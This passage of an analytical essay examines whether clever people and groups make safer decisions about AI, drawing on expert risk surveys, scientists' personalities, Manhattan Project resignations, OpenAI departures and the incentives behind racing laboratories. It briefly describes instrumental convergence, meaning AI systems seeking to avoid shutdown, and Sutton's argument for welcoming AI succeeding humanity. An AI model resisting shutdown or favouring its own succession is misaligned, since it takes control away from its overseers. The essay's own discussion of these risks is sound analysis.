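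This matters for AI, where reputations for brilliance are public. When a researcher famous for mathematical talent deals with a regulator or a less celebrated rival, the situation is more like the second experiment than the first, in which everyone's partners had similar scores.

### Are clever groups made of clever people?

The games above involved pairs, whereas laboratories and governments make decisions in larger groups. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley and colleagues, reported on two studies of 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. In the first study, a single factor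 accounted for 43 percent of the variation in performance.

A group's score was only weakly related to its members' intelligence. The score's correlation with their average intelligence was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 percent of the variation, and its correlation with the intelligence of the cleverest member was 0.19. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if no one dominated the conversation, and if they included more women, who scored higher on the eyes test.

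Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta could not reproduce this. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) reported three studies with 312 people in which members' IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Groups did no better when they had more women or shared the conversation more evenly. People with higher IQs also did better on the eyes test, so some of what had looked like social skill may have been ordinary intelligence.

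In 2021, Woolley and others analysed a much larger sample of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor in group performance, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger sample strengthens their case, but many of the studies came from the same circle of researchers, and the disagreement with Bates and Gupta is substantial. It would be rash to build a laboratory on the assumption that its members' intelligence hardly matters, or that only their intelligence matters.

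The experimenters also chose the tasks for all these groups. Nobody tested whether clever groups are better at deciding whether to abandon a task, which is the decision that people worried about AI care about most.

### What AI researchers think of the danger

Surveys of AI researchers show how a large group of able, well-informed people judge this danger. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

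Some researchers think that questions like this exaggerate the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey and declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who expect doom. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, replies that four wordings gave similar results, with a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. That is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded phrase caused the result, but the results could still be skewed if sceptics like Dietterich stayed away.

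Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words. The thousands of answers were mostly about immediate harms to society and much less about extinction. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, since a person can assign a small probability to a disaster without thinking about it much.

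People who know more about the subject tend to be somewhat more concerned. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and tested their familiarity with ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

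The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Differences on specific questions were larger. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But Field's survey also found that the most concerned people knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. Worry may also come first and lead people to read about safety. Selection can produce a very large gap in concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median audience member at a Harvard event on AI risk put the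 danger at around 50 percent before the speakers began. Field's survey had a response rate of only about 10 percent, and most of its few safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded it.

Field's study included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If sceptics only lacked information, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. With about 22 readers for each passage, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and people learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from an education. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that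 able people will agree once someone explains the argument.

Being good at AI research also doesn't make people good at predicting where it will lead. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked another group about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same question, and that group's forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Researchers with more citations did not differ significantly from others in when they expected machines to surpass people at every task.

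One forecast from the survey has already proved badly wrong. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI helped prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. People who underestimate what AI can do don't necessarily underestimate its danger, but those who expected to have decades to prepare may well have worried less.

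Experts also disagree about which danger should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three areas of risk that concerned them most over the next few years. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Kauk notes that specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, give estimates of the risk to humanity's existence that differ roughly tenfold. Both groups have a claim to good judgement, but at least one of them must be far from the truth.

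The disagreement is just as wide among the most eminent researchers. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. LeCun thinks the probability of such a catastrophe is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts it at 99 percent. A government that hired any of them to assess the danger of AI would get someone of exceptional ability, but the answer would depend on which one it chose.

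## Which traits other than intelligence shaped what gifted people did?

Hinton and LeCun are about equally eminent but disagree sharply about the danger of AI, so something besides ability must explain the difference. Psychologists have studied scientists' temperaments since the 1950s, but mostly to learn what makes them productive. Hard work and persistence help a scientist who designs weapons as much as one who treats cancer. The purpose of their work depends on other things, such as their beliefs, their loyalties and what they would lose by quitting, and the evidence about those comes mainly from individual lives.

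### What makes a gifted researcher productive?

The psychologist Gregory Feist combined the results of studies from 1950 to 1998. In the 26 that compared scientists with non-scientists, scientists were about half a standard deviation more conscientious. Other traits separated the more creative scientists from the less creative ones. Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* reports Feist's finding that the more creative scientists were 0.39 standard deviations higher in extraversion and 0.31 higher in openness to experience (a liking for new ideas and variety). These differences are modest. If openness follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen creative scientist would be more open than a less creative one about 59 percent of the time.

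*Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* (Roberts, Feist and colleagues, 2024) adds ambition, dominance, low agreeableness and intelligence to the list of traits. Disagreeable people care less about pleasing others, which could help a scientist hold on to an idea that colleagues dislike. Most of this evidence comes from the 20th century, and Roberts and his co-authors want researchers to test whether it holds for people other than older white men.

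Some of these differences might be differences in ability, so the most useful studies compare people of similar ability. In 1971 Ravenna Helson compared creative and less creative women mathematicians of similar IQ. Observers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to described the creative ones as more rebellious and less conventional in their thinking. Feist and Frank Barron later used a 44-year study that assessed people's personality and intellect at 27 and their lifetime creativity at 72. Personality explained up to 20 percent of the variation in creativity beyond what ratings of intellect and potential explained. All the measures together explained a little over a third.

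In a 1980 study of 196 academic psychologists, Robert Helmreich and colleagues found that those who enjoyed hard work and difficult tasks published more and received more citations. Those who enjoyed beating other people also published more, but received fewer citations. A laboratory that recruits for competitiveness might therefore get more output without better ideas, though this study is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

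*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) followed 714 people who were doctoral students at leading American universities in 1992, nearly all in the physical sciences, engineering or mathematics. Twenty-five years later, 152 of them met the study's definition of a leader, for instance by having tenure at a major research university or at least 20 patents. The leaders had not scored significantly higher than the others on the graduate entrance exam, but they had worked longer hours in their mid-30s. Male leaders averaged 56.5 hours a week, against 49.4 for other men, and female leaders averaged 51.9, against 46.0 for other women.

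Neither result is conclusive. About 30 percent of the men got the highest possible score in mathematics on the exam, so it couldn't distinguish the very able from the extraordinary. Success may also have caused the long hours, because some future leaders were probably running laboratories by their mid-30s. Figures from the start of graduate school avoid that problem but are mixed. Women who later became leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study, compared with 51 for other women, but there was no significant difference among men.

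*High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems* also found that each extra weekly hour of research raised an academic's odds of being a top performer by 3.8 percent. Seven extra hours would raise the odds by about 30 percent (1.038^7).

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, believed that effort mattered far more than this. He compared knowledge to compound interest, and said that of two people with about the same ability, one who works 10 percent more will produce more than twice as much. If productivity compounds at a rate proportional to the hours worked, his claim holds only if the other person's productivity grows at least a thousandfold (2^10) over the same period. If it grew tenfold over a career, the harder worker would be only about 26 percent ahead (10^0.1).

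McCabe and colleagues found that the students who became leaders were more agreeable, confident and dominant than the others. The finding on agreeableness contradicts the older research, most likely because the studies measured different kinds of success. Much of the older research studied creativity, whereas professors and executives get their posts partly by working well with others. In AI, someone with an unpopular idea may need to be both creative and good at working with others, because testing the idea at scale takes many colleagues and a lot of compute.

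Nobody has comparable test results for leading AI researchers. Margaret Kern, Paul McCarthy and colleagues came closest when they used software to infer personality from the tweets of nearly 130,000 people in more than 3,500 occupations. Programmers resembled scientists, who scored high in openness and low in agreeableness and conscientiousness. The low conscientiousness is the opposite of what Feist found. Tweets may reflect how people write in public more than how they work.

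### The stubborn people who were wrong

Openness, hard work and indifference to others' opinions seem to fit the researchers who kept working on neural networks before AlexNet. But their persistence is famous because they turned out to be right. Rosenblatt was as committed to neural networks as any of them but died in 1971, long before the field recovered. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost 40 years with much less success.

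Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose 100 researchers, 50 stubborn and 50 flexible, each back a different unpopular idea. In each group, five of the ideas would work if someone pursued them for 20 years, but the flexible researchers give up after five years. All five successes then belong to stubborn people, and a historian who studies only the successes will conclude that stubbornness leads to success. The historian will miss the other 45 stubborn researchers, who spent 20 years on ideas that failed, and the flexible ones, who had 15 years to do something else.

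Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. A biographer may call the same trait vision in someone who succeeded and obstinacy in someone who failed. A fair test would record researchers' temperaments, and which unpopular ideas they backed, before anyone knew the results. McCabe and colleagues recorded students' temperaments before their careers began, but not which ideas the students backed.

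### From ability to direction

The psychologist Lewis Terman, who began following gifted Californian children in the 1920s, wrote late in his career that tests of ability can't predict "what direction the achievement will take". Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, quote him and report that a child's interests and values help predict this direction. In one study of 677 precocious children, tests of ability and values at 13 helped predict whether those who became eminent would do so in science, the humanities or another field.

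These predictions don't extend to what people do within a field. Someone interested in physics can work on medical scanners or on bombs. AI capabilities and AI safety also appeal to people with much the same interests, so a test that identifies a future AI researcher may be of little use in predicting which of the two that person will choose.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*,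 Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, and some were at least as gifted. The reason they most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

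Richard Feynman, one of the most brilliant physicists who stayed, gave another explanation in a 1981 BBC interview. He said his mistake had been to forget why he had joined, so he did not reconsider when Germany was defeated: "I simply didn't think, okay?" More intelligence would hardly have helped him, because he could easily have answered the question of whether to stay if he had asked it.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where Rotblat and Feynman worked, told a government hearing in 1954 that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. The design available then was clumsy. By 1951 Edward Teller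 and Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better one, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. The new design did not address the moral objection, so his interest in the physics may have weakened his caution.

Rotblat's circumstances differed from the others', so conscience alone may not explain why he left. He had heard Groves's remark at first hand, and he often talked with the physicist Niels Bohr, who feared a nuclear arms race. He wasn't American, which may have made the argument about saving American lives less compelling to him, and he could return to Britain. Leaving was still unpleasant, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of accusations that he planned to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the file was largely invented, but he still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was going, which kept his argument from the other physicists.

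People who refuse to join a project are easier to overlook than those who leave. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to work on the bomb, so she doesn't appear in any count of those who quit. Rotblat's departure also looks good partly because of how events turned out. It would look reckless today if German scientists had been hiding a successful bomb programme. He was unsure how much his choice revealed about his character. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

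Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. But his departure probably didn't delay the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months after he sailed.

### Hinton, LeCun and Sutton

Hinton once gave a reason for his work much like Oppenheimer's. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued research he expected governments to misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

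In May 2023, at 75, Hinton announced that he had left Google and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. His beliefs had changed more obviously than his temperament. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. The latest language models made him suspect that computers might have a better way of learning than brains do, because many copies of a network can each learn something different and share it almost instantly. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

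Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than a younger researcher would have. He was past the usual retirement age, felt too old for detailed technical work, and had sold the company he founded with his two AlexNet students to Google for $44 million. His move from an American university to Canada in the 1980s is better evidence of a lasting disposition, because he made it partly to avoid taking money from the Pentagon.

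LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and was as persistent as Hinton about neural networks. He thinks that language models understand too little about the physical world to threaten humanity, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on a different approach to AI. He was also willing to leave a powerful employer, but he did it to build the kind of AI he believed in, which shows that willingness to dissent doesn't imply caution.

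Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees with Hinton more about values than facts. Both expect machines to surpass people. But Sutton argued in *AI Succession*, a 2023 talk, that we should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it, while Hinton considers that prospect a catastrophe.

All three men might score similarly for independence and persistence on a personality test, yet they disagree about whether AI will become dangerous or whether an AI takeover would be bad. Temperament may have shaped these opinions too, since an anxious person may find warnings more convincing. But Hinton's case suggests that temperament doesn't determine them, because he changed his mind about the danger within a few months after decades of working on the technology.

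### Leaving OpenAI

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team studying how to control superhuman AI, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had studied philosophy, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

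All three thought superhuman AI could be extremely dangerous, but they made different choices afterwards. Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Kokotajlo stopped working for companies that build AI and founded the AI Futures Project. The same fear can lead people to start a competing laboratory if they trust themselves to build AI safely, or to stop building AI if they think competition itself is the problem.

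Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. OpenAI's exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company, and staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. Kokotajlo kept his, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

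Joshua Achiam had also feared what commercial pressure would do to OpenAI, but he stayed and in September 2024 became its head of mission alignment. Judging by his earlier defence of Altman's record, he trusted the company's leaders more than Kokotajlo did, or at least expected their likely replacements to be worse. Loyalty or money may also have influenced him, but we can't tell how much, because someone who stays for the shares may give the same explanation as someone who stays to improve the company.

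OpenAI's exit papers also distorted the evidence. Anyone who left over safety and signed the promise could not say so in public, so the known dissenters are disproportionately people who were willing or able to risk the money. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They may have been as worried as Kokotajlo, but they had more to lose by giving their names.

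### Are isolated gifted people drawn to AI?

Some people worry that AI attracts gifted people whose childhoods or temperaments make them more likely to take risks with it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suspects that some bright children end up trying to build AGI because of traumatic upbringings. He doesn't know how many, and writes that it "could be 4% or 40%".

He suggests several ways this might happen. Children stifled by school may turn to fields it doesn't control. Those who take rules seriously may lose faith in society when they see adults pretending to follow them. A child with few intellectual equals may get used to projects that one person can do without permission, and so compare AI with other solitary projects instead of with what large groups could achieve. He thinks that if such children spent more time with other very bright children, they might do science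 together "rather than trying to build a scientist". He calls all this "quite speculative".

Benson-Tilsen adds in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that extremely intelligent people might tend to break norms, or become so impressed by their own abilities that they misjudge when breaking one is justified. He lists this as a possible objection to amplifying intelligence, but says he doesn't believe many of the objections he lists.

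Nobody has tested these conjectures, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The scientific leaders whom McCabe and colleagues studied were more cooperative than their fellow students, which doesn't fit the idea of a transgressive loner, but few of them were computer scientists. McCabe and colleagues also compared the students' schooling from childhood on, including gifted programmes and skipped grades, and found no clear differences between the leaders and the rest. But schooling is only part of the upbringing Benson-Tilsen has in mind, and they were comparing more and less successful scientists, not people who did and didn't choose AI. Lubinski and Benbow cite a 35-year study of 1,636 precocious young people which found no evidence that moving ahead of their age group at school had harmed their psychological well-being. This counts against the idea that separation from children of the same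 age does lasting damage, but it is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's suggestion, since moving ahead may bring gifted children closer to their intellectual equals.

The conjecture about solitary work also fits AI in 2000 better than AI in 2026. In 2000, a young person who wanted to build general AI had few colleagues and little prospect of pay. The work now involves large teams and offers money and prestige, so it attracts many people who have never felt isolated.

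A proper test would compare the childhoods of equally able people who went into AI capabilities, AI safety and an unrelated field such as pure mathematics. If isolation were equally common in all three groups, it couldn't explain why people choose AI. If it were more common in both AI groups, it might explain their interest in AI but not why some work on capabilities and others on safety. Childhood alone also can't explain why Yudkowsky, who left school after the eighth grade, first wanted to hasten superhuman AI and later came to fear it.

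## How do pay, status and competition decide what able people work on?

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise OpenAI. Most researchers never face so stark a choice. They choose between job offers, and pay, prestige and rivalry between employers may influence what they work on more than their abilities or temperaments do. The argument runs like this:

1. Able people respond to rewards.
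2. Capabilities work pays sooner than safety work, gives quicker feedback and carries more prestige.
3. So most of any extra ability will go into capabilities unless the rewards change.

If two jobs appeal to a researcher about equally, a slightly better offer or a more famous colleague is enough to decide which one they take, so this argument doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or reckless.

### Do able people follow rewards?

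AI companies act as if pay helps decide what able people work on. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes an offer that Meta reportedly made to one researcher of $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, enough to pay 1,250 postdoctoral researchers $50,000 each.

Universities are losing some of their most promising people to industry. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 model of these departures, based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to leave in the following year as researchers ten years in with average citations. The two groups differ in both age and citations, so the comparison doesn't show how much either matters alone. Young people may move more easily because they have no tenure to give up.

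The model also doesn't show that academics leave for the money. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced AI models. He is quoted in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Tsimerman, the best-known academic to join a laboratory in 2026, gave safety as his reason.

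Researchers also give up pay for other things they value. Schneier and Sanders report that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20 percent less than those that don't. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, leading researchers list access to compute, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to pursue their own approach as things they value. In 2026, Lilian Weng, who had helped lead safety work at OpenAI, left the start-up she had co-founded, because the role was harming her health. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

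The evidence supports the claim that able people respond to rewards, if rewards include more than money. Their choices are therefore harder to predict from pay alone, but employers and funders have more ways to influence them.

### Does capabilities work offer more?

Pay differs more between employers than between capabilities and safety work. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Students expect to earn less than staff anywhere, but this gap is far larger than the 20 percent of pay that researchers will give up to publish. A safety researcher can avoid most of that gap by joining a company that builds advanced AI.

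Doing so gives the researcher a financial interest in the company's growth. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the company's initial value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, an employee's 0.01% stake would be worth $150 million. If a long pause in training cut the share price by 10%, that employee would lose $15 million on paper, whether they worked on capabilities or safety.

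Some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, and others fear that AI will soon automate their work and end their bargaining power. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about people joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission.

The difference in feedback is clearer. A team trying to make a model better at programming can test it on problems with known answers and learn within hours whether it has improved. Safety researchers often have no such test. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in its explanation of a change to its safety policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous,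 and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

Some safety work gives quick feedback. For example, engineers can measure how often a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and how often it blocks harmless questions by mistake. Rewards may therefore also draw people who work on safety towards problems that are easy to measure, and away from studying what a much more capable system would do.

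Safety research is at less of a disadvantage in prestige than it used to be. Krueger says most academics used to regard it as "very fringe". But applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

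Inside companies, safety researchers may still find it harder to win recognition for bad news than for good news. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, and said fear of refusal affected which projects people started. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but they describe a problem that higher pay for safety researchers wouldn't solve.

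### How much ability goes into safety?

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. That includes work on risks other than catastrophe. Only a few hundred people worked directly on catastrophic risk in 2022. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superhuman AI, but Leike said his team struggled to get enough compute.

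Spending is even more lopsided. Schneier and Sanders report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI over roughly two years from January 2024. On average, the four companies spent about that much every five hours in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because most of the companies' money went on data centres that also serve customers, and companies also fund their own safety research.

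These figures fit the claim that most talent goes into capabilities work, but they don't prove that able people prefer that work. MATS turns away the great majority of its applicants. Some may be unsuitable, but others may end up in capabilities because companies building AI have more jobs to offer. In that case, funding more safety jobs and supervisors would help more than persuading researchers to care about safety.

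Safety's share of AI researchers can grow even if most newcomers work on capabilities. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 50 on safety, and of 100 able newcomers, 80 join capabilities and 20 join safety. The number of people working on capabilities grows by 8 percent and the number working on safety by 40 percent. Whether this makes the world safer depends on what each group achieves, which headcounts don't measure.

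### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's founders had tried to protect decisions about safety from money by putting a non-profit board in charge. The board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

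Loyalty is the simplest explanation. Many staff had worked with Altman for years, the board had barely explained its decision, and some, like Achiam, thought his likely replacements would be worse for safety.

But the staff also had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Other investors were offering to trade shares at a valuation above $100 billion until the news broke, when that market dried up and left deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars unfinished (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

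Signing also carried little risk. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and Fortune (2023) reported that the head of Salesforce, another software company, would match the full pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Few employees seem to have wanted to leave. Current and former employees later said they disliked the idea of working for Microsoft and had used the letter to bargain, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

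Peer pressure could explain why the letter was almost unanimous. Someone who doubts a petition can easily decline to sign when half their colleagues have signed, but when only 23 people haven't, each of them is conspicuous and may have to work for the man they declined to support. This is an inference from the number of signatures, which would be the same if the staff had all sincerely agreed.

Comparing when people signed could help separate these explanations. If money mattered most, people with more shares probably signed sooner than colleagues who had worked with Altman for as long. If peer pressure mattered most, the doubters probably signed late, after most of their own team. We can't tell these cases apart from the total number of signatures, and many people probably had more than one motive.

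Whatever the reasons, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Its authority depended on staff whose wealth, jobs and friendships gave them reason to want him back. Their ability had not changed between Friday and Monday, and if they had been more able, their threat to leave would have been more effective.

### Why each laboratory keeps going

Competition between companies can produce a similar result even when they would all like to slow down. Suppose two equally strong laboratories are competing for a prize worth 12 points. Each laboratory that continues creates a danger that takes 4 points from each laboratory. If both continue or both pause, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 6 points on average. If only one continues, it wins the prize.

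In the table, laboratory A's result comes first and laboratory B's second.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | −4, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B pauses, A gets 8 points by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A loses 2 by continuing and 4 by pausing. Whatever B does, A is better off continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and lose 2 points each, although each would have gained 6 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the harm from betrayal now includes a disaster.

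Whatever its rival does, a laboratory that continues raises its chance of winning by half, which is worth 6 points, and adds 4 points of danger. If it added 7 points of danger instead, it would do better to pause, again whatever its rival did. So the dilemma depends on each laboratory thinking that it adds fairly little danger itself.

Caring about safety can lead a laboratory to race harder. Suppose A believes the world will be 5 points better off if A wins instead of B, because A is more careful. If A counts those points as its own, the prize rises from 12 points to 17, and A gains 8.5 by continuing. A would continue even if doing so added 7 points of danger, whereas a company that cared only about the original prize would pause.

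Nate Soares criticises this way of thinking in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute is now called. He says the leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares isn't sure what is right in that situation, but he thinks anyone who builds superintelligence for this reason has an even greater duty to try to change the situation.

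One way to change the circumstances in the table could be to fine laboratories for continuing. Any fine above 2 points would make pausing the better choice for both. Each could also promise to pause if the other does, which leaves only two outcomes: both pause and gain 6 points each, or both continue and lose 2 each. These promises work only if each laboratory can check what the other is doing, which is difficult when companies keep their training secret.

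The table assumes that both laboratories would rather pause together than race. A laboratory that is behind, or thinks the danger is negligible, may see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. That laboratory has nothing to gain from an agreement, so reaching one would take outside pressure.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to safeguards. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to protect it better against theft and misuse. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026.

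Anthropic gave its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which blames "a collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the payoff table, Anthropic is refusing to be the laboratory that pauses alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

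Anthropic also gave more specific explanations: tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For instance, a company would probably need help from national security agencies to protect a model from the most capable foreign spies.

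The original commitment was weaker than many people believed. According to AI governance researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

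Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. It also made some commitments that depend on its rivals. As long as it keeps a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe. It will also delay to match its rivals if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the danger.

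These conditional promises are a sensible response to the payoff table, but they may never apply. Anthropic seldom has a clear lead for long, and one careless competitor releases it from the promise to match the others. If every company adopted the same terms, each could wait for strong evidence about the rest before acting.

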